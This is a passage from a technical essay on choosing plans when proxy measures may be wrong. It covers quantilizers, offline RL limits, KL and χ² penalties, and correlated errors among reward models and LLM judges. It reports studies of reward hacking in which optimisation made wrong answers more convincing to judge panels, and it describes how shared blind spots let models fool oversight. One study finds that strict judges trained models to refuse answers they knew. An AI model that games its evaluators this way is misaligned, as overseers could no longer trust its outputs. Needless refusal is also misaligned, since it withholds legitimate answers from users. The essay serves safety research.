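This version of the rule needs no common unit, because it uses only each measure's ranking of the plans. Units matter again if the council is surer of its credences. If it gives each hypothesis a credence of at least c, the lowest expected value of X is 2 + 30c, which beats the status quo once c exceeds 0.1. For c between 0.1 and 0.28, the council prefers both X and Y to the status quo but cannot rank X against Y, so the theory allows either. Bewley admits that one may see this as a defect, but suspects that the indeterminacy is real.

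Bewley proposes the theory because it helps explain economic behaviour that otherwise seems puzzling, such as how seldom people bet with each other. Two people who maximise expected value but assign different probabilities to an event should both welcome a bet on it. In Bewley's theory, they bet only if the lowest probability one of them assigns to the event is above the highest the other assigns.

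One objection is that the rule favours whatever is already in place. If the city already had plan X, no other plan would match its income score, so the council would keep X. The order of proposals matters too. Suppose the first proposal is plan N, which scores 9 for income and 6 each for satisfaction and health. The council adopts N and then cannot move to Y, because Y scores one point lower for income, even though it scores eight points higher for satisfaction and two points higher for health.

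Bewley concedes that inertia is an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not implied by it, and that choosing an option one cannot rank against the status quo would be equally rational. But he argues that inertia saves people from constantly revising their plans and protects them from exploitation. A council without inertia might pay a small fee to swap Y for X, since it cannot rank them, and another to swap X for Z. It would then gladly pay to swap Z for Y, and would be back where it started with less money. A council with inertia would refuse the first swap.

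### Forbidden regions in a learned model

Some offline reinforcement learning methods set a hard limit on disagreement. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) train four networks on a fixed record of a simulated robot's movements. Each network predicts the robot's next state from its present state and action. If any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the method classifies that combination of state and action as unknown. In the model the agent uses for planning, unknown combinations lead to a state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and which the agent can never leave. Kidambi and colleagues assume that the reward function is known, so the disagreement is about what will happen, not about its value.

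They prove that a policy's value in this altered model can exceed its real value only by small error terms, provided that the combinations classified as known really are predictable. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

2R/(1 − γ) × the average of γ^T.

R is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and T is the number of steps before the best policy first enters the unknown region. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, total reward lies between −100 and 100. The bound is 1.3 if the best policy enters the unknown region after 500 steps, and 73 if it enters after 100. Kidambi and colleagues also show that in the worst case, no method that uses only the recorded data can do much better.

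In tests on 20 combinations of robot and dataset, MOReL scored highest in 12, while the next best method scored highest in five. MOReL's results depended heavily on the dataset. On the four-legged "Ant" robot, it scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy but 1,001 with data from random movements.

MOPO, a related method, subtracts a penalty where MOReL cuts the region off, as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. On a second set of benchmarks, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6. But MOReL was ahead on all eight datasets for two of the robots and behind on all four for the third, so these results don't settle whether a hard limit is better than a penalty. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind.

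### A limit for each proxy

A developer can also set a separate limit on how far to trust each proxy. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) study language models trained on several reward models at once, each of which scores a different aspect of the text. For each reward model, they look for the score beyond which it stops being a useful guide, and they constrain training to keep the language model from exceeding that score. The constraints also set the weights of the reward models, which change during training. Moskovitz and colleagues find that these limits depend on how strongly the reward models correlate, so measuring each one in isolation is risky.

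The council could imitate this by ignoring any points above 10 on each measure. X then averages 5.33, Z 7.33 and Y 8.67, so the council picks Y.

The limits are hard to find. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one method, which is to train a language model on the proxy without a KL penalty and plot its outputs' proxy scores against their scores from a gold reward model. Training then aims for the proxy score at the limit while staying as close as possible to the reference policy. But a developer who could consult the true value this often would need the proxy less. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a method that searches for the limits during a single training run.

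Drug designers have a similar problem. A program that searches for molecules with high predicted activity may propose molecules unlike any that the predictor was trained on. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) describes DyRAMO, a system that confines the search to molecules on which several predictors should all be reliable. The team used it to design molecules that block EGFR, a protein targeted by some cancer drugs. Three predictors estimated the molecules' activity against EGFR, stability in the body and ability to cross cell membranes.

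Each predictor has an *applicability domain*, which contains every molecule whose similarity to at least one molecule in the predictor's training data reaches a chosen threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. A molecule inside all three domains gets a reward equal to the weighted geometric mean of its three predicted properties, and any other molecule gets zero.

The predictors had different training data, so strict levels may leave no overlap between their domains, while loose ones admit molecules on which the predictions are poor. Nobody can tell in advance whether a given overlap contains any good molecules. DyRAMO therefore runs the whole design process repeatedly with different levels, and looks for the combination that maximises

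(geometric mean of the three reliability levels, rescaled) × (average reward of the top 10 percent of molecules).

DyRAMO settled on similarity levels of 0.66 for activity, which Yoshizawa and colleagues had given priority, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for membrane crossing. The resulting molecules had high predicted activity and contained a chemical structure typical of known EGFR drugs. Without the limits, the search also found molecules with high predicted values, but they looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. DyRAMO's designs included an approved drug. Because the training data already contained good molecules, Yoshizawa and colleagues also ran the process with the approved EGFR drugs removed from that data.

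DyRAMO's outer search reintroduces an exchange rate between reliability and predicted reward. If it lowers one of the three rescaled reliability levels from 0.8 to 0.6, the geometric mean falls by 9 percent, so the change raises the overall score if predicted reward rises by more than about 10 percent. The predictors' errors can therefore influence how reliable the search requires predictions to be. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum for each level before seeing any results.

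### Sampling from a trusted distribution

A limit on distance needs a baseline. The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor, then at the research institute MIRI, presented at a workshop in 2016, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans a competent planning office would draw up. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The abstract of her paper gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because its goal doesn't include avoiding one.

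Suppose that action a has probability p(a) under the trusted distribution and a harm h(a) that is never negative. The quantilizer picks a with probability p(a)/q if a is in the top fraction and never otherwise, apart from a possible adjustment at the boundary. Its probability is therefore at most p(a)/q for every action. Multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution.

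The proof holds for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of. If one in 10,000 of the planning office's plans would be disastrous, a council that picks from the top 1 percent has at most a 1 percent chance of picking a disastrous one, while a council that maximises the proxy may pick one every time.

Best-of-n has a similar bound, because it picks any option with at most n times its original probability. With 1,000 candidates, the expected harm is at most 1,000 times the baseline's. The quantilizer has a lower risk but gives up some value. If the proxy and the true value are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, a random pick from the top 1 percent by proxy has an expected true value 2.40 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.92 for the best of 1,000.

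The bound is useful only if the baseline is very safe. The risk also accumulates, so a council that makes a hundred such decisions, each with a 1 percent risk of disaster, should expect one disaster. Applying the rule to each step of a plan gives a much weaker guarantee than applying it to the whole plan. With q = 10 percent and ten steps, the probability of a particular sequence could rise by a factor of ten billion.

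### Limiting the average ratio

A quantilizer limits how much more likely *any* option becomes. A looser approach limits the average. As in the discussion of worst-case choice, let L be how many times more likely an output is under the new policy than under the reference policy. The average size of the proxy's error under the new policy equals the average of L × |error| under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

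√C × ε,

where C is the average of L² under the reference policy, or 1 + χ², and ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error there. If ε is 0.1, the expected error is at most 0.2 when C is 4, and at most 1 when C is 100.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply this to choosing among a language model's answers. They call C the *coverage coefficient* of a target policy. C is large if the reference policy rarely produces the answers that the target policy prefers. They prove that every selection method falls short of the target by at least a quarter of √C × ε in some cases. More computation does not help, because the method has access only to the proxy.

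Best-of-n cannot reach this limit in general. With few candidates it may miss the good answers, but the possible loss from the proxy's errors grows in proportion to √n. Even at the best n, the guaranteed loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the limit shrinks as ε. When ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring the other factors. With the right n, best-of-n does nearly as well as any method if no answer is more than a modest number of times likelier under the target policy than under the reference policy.

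Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises χ². It multiplies each answer's probability by

L = max(0, (r − b)/β),

where r is the answer's proxy score, β sets the strength of the penalty and b is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The method draws a first batch of answers to estimate b, then draws more answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to L.

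An answer's weight thus rises linearly with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates flattering answers, a KL penalty of strength 0.25 let their share rise from 0.1 to 75 percent. With InferenceTimePessimism at β = 0.25, it rises only to 0.9 percent. Comparing the two penalties at the same strength is fair for small departures, where they are nearly equal. InferenceTimePessimism would still fail with a much weaker penalty, since half of the answers are flattering at β = 0.004.

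With the right β, the method's loss matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor, and drawing more candidates cannot weaken its guarantee. In tests on school mathematics problems with several language models, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy under InferenceTimePessimism stayed high. Huang and colleagues found that tuning β matters for performance, but the ideal value depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

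### A tiny distance and a huge reward

KL divergence is still the usual distance for language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a KL penalty as part of the standard training method, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the penalty alone has proved inadequate against reward hacking.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show one way this approach can fail. They prove that if the proxy scores of the reference policy's outputs have a heavy upper tail, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

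Their construction makes a policy produce outputs with proxy scores above t with probability c/t, and leaves it otherwise almost unchanged. These outputs add at least about c to the average score, however large t is. The KL cost is about

(c/t) × ln( (c/t) / P(t) ),

where P(t) is how often the reference policy exceeds t. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls to zero as t rises.

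For example, suppose that a proxy score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t of at least 1, and that c is 10.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Gain in average proxy score | KL divergence | χ² | Largest L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10 trillion |

The reference policy's average score is 1.5, and both policies raise that average elevenfold. If the true value has a light tail, its average barely changes, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before. A KL penalty of any fixed strength would favour such a policy.

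The other two distances in the table grow as t rises. A limit on the largest L, as in a quantilizer, rules out this trick whenever the average score is finite. A limit on χ² also rules it out if the variance is finite, because the gain in proxy score is at most √χ² times the standard deviation. If the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, as when the probability falls as 1/t^1.5, χ² also shrinks to zero and the trick works. Limiting only the share of outputs that change is worse than any of these, because even with a light tail, a policy could change a few outputs to ones with arbitrarily high scores.

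Another remedy is to cap the proxy score, which makes its extreme values harmless. Kwa and colleagues caution that this can distort the goal if the true value has a heavy tail. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used two reward models to score 30,000 random texts, and one of the two to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one set of random texts was ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme scores found one that scored only 1.9 points above the language model's average. It was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. At that KL divergence, best-of-n could choose from about 1.7 million candidates.

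Heavy tails probably don't explain the reward hacking seen so far. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. They suspect that quality has fallen in experiments because error and true value are dependent. The theorem about heavy tails also shows only that harmful policies exist, and training may not find them.

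### What to do outside the region

A rule that excludes an option needs a fallback. The simplest is to keep a default, which works for a council that can tolerate the status quo for another year. But a self-driving car in unfamiliar traffic has no safe default, because stopping may be as dangerous as going on.

A chooser can also gather information that separates the hypotheses. The council already knows what plan X does to income, satisfaction and health, but not which of them matters, so a trial of X in one district would not be enough by itself. Suppose it could find out reliably whether residents who had lived under both X and S were better off under X. If they were, income is the true value and the council should pick X, which is worth 30. Otherwise, only satisfaction and health remain, and the council can pick Y without finding out which of the two is right, because Y is at least as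 good as any other plan on both. With equal credences, learning the answer raises the expected value of the council's choice to 17.3, compared with 12 for X and 10 for Y without it.

In 2008, the computer scientists Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" learning, which formally requires a learner to ask when it can't predict accurately. For each new case, the learner must either make a prediction or output "I don't know" and receive the answer. With high probability, all its predictions must be within ε of the truth, and it must output "I don't know" no more than a reasonable number of times.

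If the list of hypotheses is finite and the answers are always correct, a learner can meet this requirement by predicting only when all the remaining hypotheses agree and asking otherwise. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with 1,024 hypotheses asks at most 1,023 questions. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the learner never makes a mistake. For yes-or-no questions, a learner that followed the majority of the remaining hypotheses would make at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Avoiding those ten mistakes may take about a thousand questions, which is worthwhile only if a mistake can be very harmful.

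In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter study an agent that can, at any step, let a mentor such as a human operator act in its place. The agent has a prior over many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a chosen level, and plans for the worst case among them.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it does not cause a kind of event that has never happened before, even one its designers could not have described.

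The second result assumes that, for every model that fits the past, the agent also considers a similar one that makes the same predictions until the new event happens and gives no reward afterwards. The agent cannot tell the two apart from past evidence, so if it is pessimistic enough, it avoids the event. The results also assume that the true world is among the agent's models. The agent is an idealisation that would need far more computing power than any real system has. The first result also guarantees little if the mentor performs badly.

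### When the best options lie outside

The main objection to these limits is that they may exclude the best options. If income is the true value, a council that keeps to a spread of 1 gets 7 points instead of 30. MOReL could not make up for a record of random movements, and a quantilizer rarely finds a plan far better than anything in its trusted distribution.

Defenders can reply that the region can grow. Once the council has adopted Y and seen how residents fare, plans similar to Y become ordinary cases. In drug design, *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes programs that add long, flexible chains to a molecule to raise its predicted binding to a protein, although the chains make the molecule harder to produce and less able to cross membranes. Among other remedies, it proposes repeatedly retraining the predictors on varied, experimentally verified data. Each round of experiments extends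 the range in which the predictions can be trusted.

Any growth in the set of trusted options has to come from evidence about the true value. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 10 percent treats its own choices as the trusted distribution for the next round. Each round looks cautious, but it multiplies the bound on expected harm by ten, so after six rounds the bound is a million times the original baseline. A chooser who checks the true results after each round can remove harmful options before they become part of the baseline.

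Feedback is least useful for options that people cannot try on a small scale or undo. A council can test a new bus route for a month, but if it demolishes the old town, it cannot restore it when residents say they miss it.

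## Errors that all the proxies share

So far, the city council has assumed that one of its three measures is the true value. But all three could be wrong, because they come from the same survey of residents, and anything that distorts the survey can distort all of them at once.

A new plan W (unrelated to the plan W in the discussion of rescaling) closes the city's hostels and cheapest housing. Many of the poorest and sickest residents lose their addresses, so the survey no longer reaches them. Average income, satisfaction and health all rise among the people who still answer. W scores 15, 15 and 16, but its true value is −10.

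| Rule | Rating of W | Best other plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.33 | X, 12 |
| Minimum | 15 | Y, 8 |
| Lower confidence bound, k = 1 | 14.86 | Y, 7.17 |
| Best mean among plans with a spread of at most 1 | 15.33 | Z, 7.33 |

More cautious decision rules hardly help. W has the highest lower confidence bound at every k below about 22. Every measure ranks W above the status quo, Y and Z, so the unanimity rule favours it too. W also passes the limit on distance if it moves only 3 percent of the budget. Minimax regret selects X, whose largest regret is 14 compared with 15 for W, but only because X happens to have a high income score.

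We can write each proxy's score as V + c + u, where V is the true value, c is the error that all the proxies share on that option, and u is the proxy's own error. Adding c to every score raises the mean and the minimum by c and leaves the standard deviation and the spread unchanged. These rules therefore protect only against errors on which the proxies differ. A quantilizer keeps its guarantee because its bound depends on how rarely the trusted planners propose harmful plans, not on the scores.

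### What the scores cannot reveal

The council cannot find c by studying its scores more carefully. The scores would be the same whether W is worth 15 and the measures are nearly right, or W is worth −10 and every measure is about 25 too high. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove the general version in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. For any function h of the options whose average is zero, adding h to the true value and subtracting it from every proxy's error leaves all the scores unchanged. So no statistic calculated from the scores can separate the two cases without outside evidence or further assumptions.

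They also work out how much an average retains of the shared error. Let J proxies have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

and the expected variance of the scores around their mean, if the proxies have no constant offsets from each other, is

σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

As J grows, the first expression falls only to ρσ². As ρ rises, the mean becomes less reliable and disagreement shrinks. So an ensemble whose members often disagree may have a more accurate average than one whose members nearly always agree.

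Afrin and Shihab show that when an option is chosen from K candidates, its mean score across the proxies exceeds its true value by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error. The bound excludes any constant offset and assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. With 1,000 candidates and a standard deviation of 1 for each proxy's error, the bound is 3.72 for one proxy and 1.66 for five with independent errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 2.88 for five proxies and 2.63 for an unlimited number.

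### Twenty-five reward models

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of shared errors in reward models. Developers usually build a reward model in two stages. They *pretrain* a network on a large body of general text, then *fine-tune* it on human comparisons. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they fine-tuned every network five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

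The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering users as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. On ordinary held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit task averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The reward models diverged once they were used to select answers. When one model picked the best of several candidates, the others gave its choice a lower rating than it did, and models with a different pretraining seed rated the choice much lower than models with the same seed. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers from a set of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of the models reduced their agreement further.

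Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. They used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with those of the system before optimisation. On Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models, a single model's choices won 85.3 percent of comparisons on average. Averaging the scores of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90 percent. Taking the minimum score did worse overall than the other rules for combining scores, though cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean with smaller reward models on this task.

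The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to judge the outputs. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' outputs above the single models', but it detected more reward hacking under reinforcement learning than the first evaluator did. An evaluator trained on the same data as the proxies can make optimisation look safer than it is.

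Ensembles with different pretraining seeds still rewarded some of the same faults. On the assistant task, training raised the share of answers written as lists to roughly 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances for error. Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, who used labels from a gold model instead of from people.

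Ensembles often give useful estimates of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences in training change whether a model rates an answer as good. Far from the training data, however, all the members may extend the same pattern. Suppose raters have compared only short answers and slightly prefer the longer ones, and five reward models each learn to add between 0.9 and 1.1 points for every extra 100 words. For 1,000 extra words, all five add between 9 and 11 points.

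The five models disagree more about longer answers, but they also score them higher on average. The standard deviation is 7 percent of the mean at every length, so the lower confidence bound (the mean minus k standard deviations) keeps rising with length unless k is above 14. None of the models lowers its score when an answer becomes long enough to waste the reader's time.

### Similar mistakes from different companies

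Errors can be correlated even across models from different companies, which one might expect to err more independently than copies of one network. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined several hundred language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

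More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and network designs. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because an accurate model's few remaining errors fall on questions with a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key, and a wrong key makes two correct models look as if they share an error. But a search would exploit tempting wrong answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. They also asked nine models to judge other models' free-text answers without a reference answer. A judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the model it was judging. After adjusting for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. A judge from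 another company may therefore still favour answers like its own.

Pairwise correlations between proxies' errors do not show how often all the proxies are wrong at once. Suppose that each of three proxies is wrong on half of all options, and that the errors of any two are independent. If either none or exactly two of them are wrong on each option, then all three are never wrong at once. If instead either exactly one or all three are wrong on each option, then all three are wrong on a quarter of the options. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases.

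Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent, and a more detailed one predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Joint failure is less harmful than agreement on a wrong answer, because models that fail in different ways still disagree.

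A panel of judges is closer to the council's position. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.39. A panel of J judges has the same error variance as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent votes, so these nine judges were equivalent to 2.2. At this correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

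All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, their separate error rates would make all nine wrong on about one item in 25,000. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. The panel as a whole was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the errors are disputed readings. Kohli's figures cover only these judges and this task.

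Agreement between newer models can mislead too. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take planted shortcuts, two judge models agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. People labelled a small sample of mostly difficult runs. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these, and matched the human label on 18 of the 23.

### Panels under optimisation

All of these studies except Eisenstein and colleagues' measured errors on fixed sets of questions. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a judge's verdicts to train a language model. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and training favoured the answers it accepted. Zhou made the model answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent,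 while the share that were correct stayed near 20 percent.

The wrong answers also became more convincing to other judges. Zhou formed a panel of three models from different companies (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) that accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers before training and 55 percent afterwards in the mildest of three runs. When Zhou trained the model on the panel's verdict, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 73 percent. A larger judge not used in the training accepted 56 percent of them before and 85 percent after.

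Correlation between the judges explains only part of the panel's failure. After training against one of the three judges, they accepted 91, 57 and 92 percent of the wrong answers. Independent judges with these rates would have unanimously accepted about 497 wrong answers, and the actual number was 581. Most of the failure therefore came from each judge's high acceptance rate, which the training had raised for all three.

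Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose that half the wrong answers are clumsy and half are plausible, and that each judge accepts 10 percent of the clumsy ones and 90 percent of the plausible ones. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their verdicts were independent, three judges would unanimously accept 12.5 percent. In fact they accept

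(0.1³ + 0.9³)/2 = 36.5 percent.

If training replaces the clumsy answers with plausible ones, the figure becomes 73 percent. Zhou proves that under this model, making wrong answers more plausible can never lower the rate at which a panel accepts them. This holds for majority voting, unanimity and any other rule under which an extra vote in favour cannot turn acceptance into rejection.

Shared errors can also hide good options. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using other models as judges. They made the judges strict because the models never learned to abstain with lenient ones. But the strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The training set included twelve questions about such capitals that the model already answered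 correctly, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those answers.

On questions outside the training set, the two models trained on the panel's verdicts refused to name 85 and 95 percent of the former capitals they could name before training. The training had not erased the answers. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" in models trained by single strict judges, those models gave the right capital for at least 90 percent of the ones they had refused.

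Ensembles still help somewhat under selection. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37 percent of the questions. Averaging the five scores picked a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the questions, while the best single model did so for 7.5 percent. The ensemble beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Taking the minimum score, penalizing disagreement and using two more elaborate rules did no better than averaging, within the margin of error.

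### Making the checks differ

Developers can try to reduce shared errors by making the proxies less alike. One way is to pretrain each member of an ensemble from scratch with a different seed. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization experiments, this raised the win rate by less than three points over an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining. The members still learned from the same text and the same human ratings. Using models from different companies may not help much either. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on errors 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement.

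The council could learn more by comparing its survey with a different kind of evidence, such as a count of people sleeping on the streets. The count has errors too, but W would make it worse for the same reason that it improves the survey. If the council averaged the count equally with three survey scores, the count would have only a quarter of the weight, and W could still win. The council would do better to use the count as a separate test that a plan must pass.

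Zhou found a way to get different evidence from the same judge. When Qwen3-4B had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted 1.2 percent of the wrong answers. When the prompt only told it to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 72 percent. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. It therefore accepts at most a fraction 1 − s of the wrong answers, where s is its own accuracy on those problems. Training against this kind of judge did not raise the judge's error rate.

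Having a judge commit to its own solution first works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answers can be matched exactly. On programming tasks, committing first made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) is about this limit. Extending the method to essays or city plans, which have no single correct answer, is still an open problem.

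Developers can also keep some evaluators out of the optimisation. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit an evaluator that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with its goal. But Zhou's larger judge was not used in training, and it still accepted far more wrong answers after training than before. Keeping an evaluator separate helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the evaluators used in training.

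Measuring shared error requires an outside standard, but errors in that standard can look like shared error. Suppose an auditor rates a sample of plans, and the council subtracts his rating from each of its three scores to estimate their errors. If he underrates a plan, all three measures appear to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab show that independent errors in the standard, with variance τ², add τ² to the covariance between every pair of estimated errors, exactly as a shared error would.

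In principle, using two auditors with independent errors solves this. The council multiplies the errors it estimates with one auditor by those it estimates with the other, and the auditors' own mistakes cancel on average. In practice, this takes a lot of data. For one mathematics task, Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers and calculated that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000. When they used two held-out reward models as the standards, the two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

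### Training for disagreement

Another approach trains the proxies to differ where the data leave room. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a method called D-BAT. It starts with a network that already fits the known examples and trains another to minimise

error on known examples + α × agreement with the first network on unfamiliar examples.

The unfamiliar examples need no labels. For yes-or-no questions, one measure of agreement is the negative logarithm of the probability that the two networks give opposite answers. A larger α puts more pressure on the new network to learn a different pattern that also explains the known examples.

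*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) adds a step for choosing between the patterns. Its method, DivDis, trains several hypotheses that all fit the known data but make different predictions on unlabelled examples from the new setting. It then uses a few labels from that setting to select the best hypothesis. As in the council's trial of plan X, the disagreement shows which new evidence would be most informative.

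For the council, "the average among people who answer" and "the average among all residents" are the same on plans that do not affect who answers. Training for disagreement might separate them if the unfamiliar examples include plans like W and the data record how many people stopped answering. If the council's files contain only survey averages, there is no way to work out from them what happened to the missing residents. The method also rewards any kind of disagreement, so a new network may base its answers on the number of pages in a plan and differ from the first network without being more accurate.

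### Too few hypotheses or too many

These methods don't specify how different the hypotheses should be. If they are too similar, the set may not include the true value. If the set contains every function that fits the known cases, a maximin council will never choose an untried plan, because some hypothesis always gives such a plan a very low value.

A compromise between the two can fail as well. Suppose the council allows that a plan may be worth less than its lowest score, by up to L points for each percent of the budget it moves. Y moves 15 percent, Z 4 percent and W 3 percent. The worst cases are then

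Y: 8 − 15L, Z: 7 − 4L, W: 15 − 3L,

while the status quo stays at 5. As L rises, Y falls below the status quo at 0.2, Z at 0.5 and W only at 3.3. The council therefore rejects both good plans long before it rejects W. To include W's true value of −10, L would have to be at least 8.3.

The council does better if it adds the single hypothesis that residents who stop answering are much worse off than the rest. Under this hypothesis, W is worth −10, and the other plans keep their scores if they do not affect who answers. Maximin then picks Y. But someone on the council has to suspect the survey to propose this hypothesis, and adding more hypotheses at random would probably not produce it. In general, building a useful set of hypotheses requires some knowledge of how the proxies could fail together.

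### Searching for plans that pass every check

Some researchers think that adding checks is the wrong approach. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* against building an agent that aims for a high rating from a grader, meaning any procedure that evaluates plans. Such an agent has a reason to look for plans the grader overrates, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. If several graders must approve a plan, the search will instead find plans that all of them overrate.

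One can reply that each independent check makes such plans rarer. If each check passes a bad plan with probability p, independently of the others, all m checks pass it with probability pᵐ. A search over K bad plans finds about K × pᵐ that pass every check. With p = 1 percent and 10²⁰ bad plans, ten checks bring the expected number down to one. Squaring the number of plans only doubles the number of checks required, so a fairly small number of checks could in principle be enough even for an enormous search.

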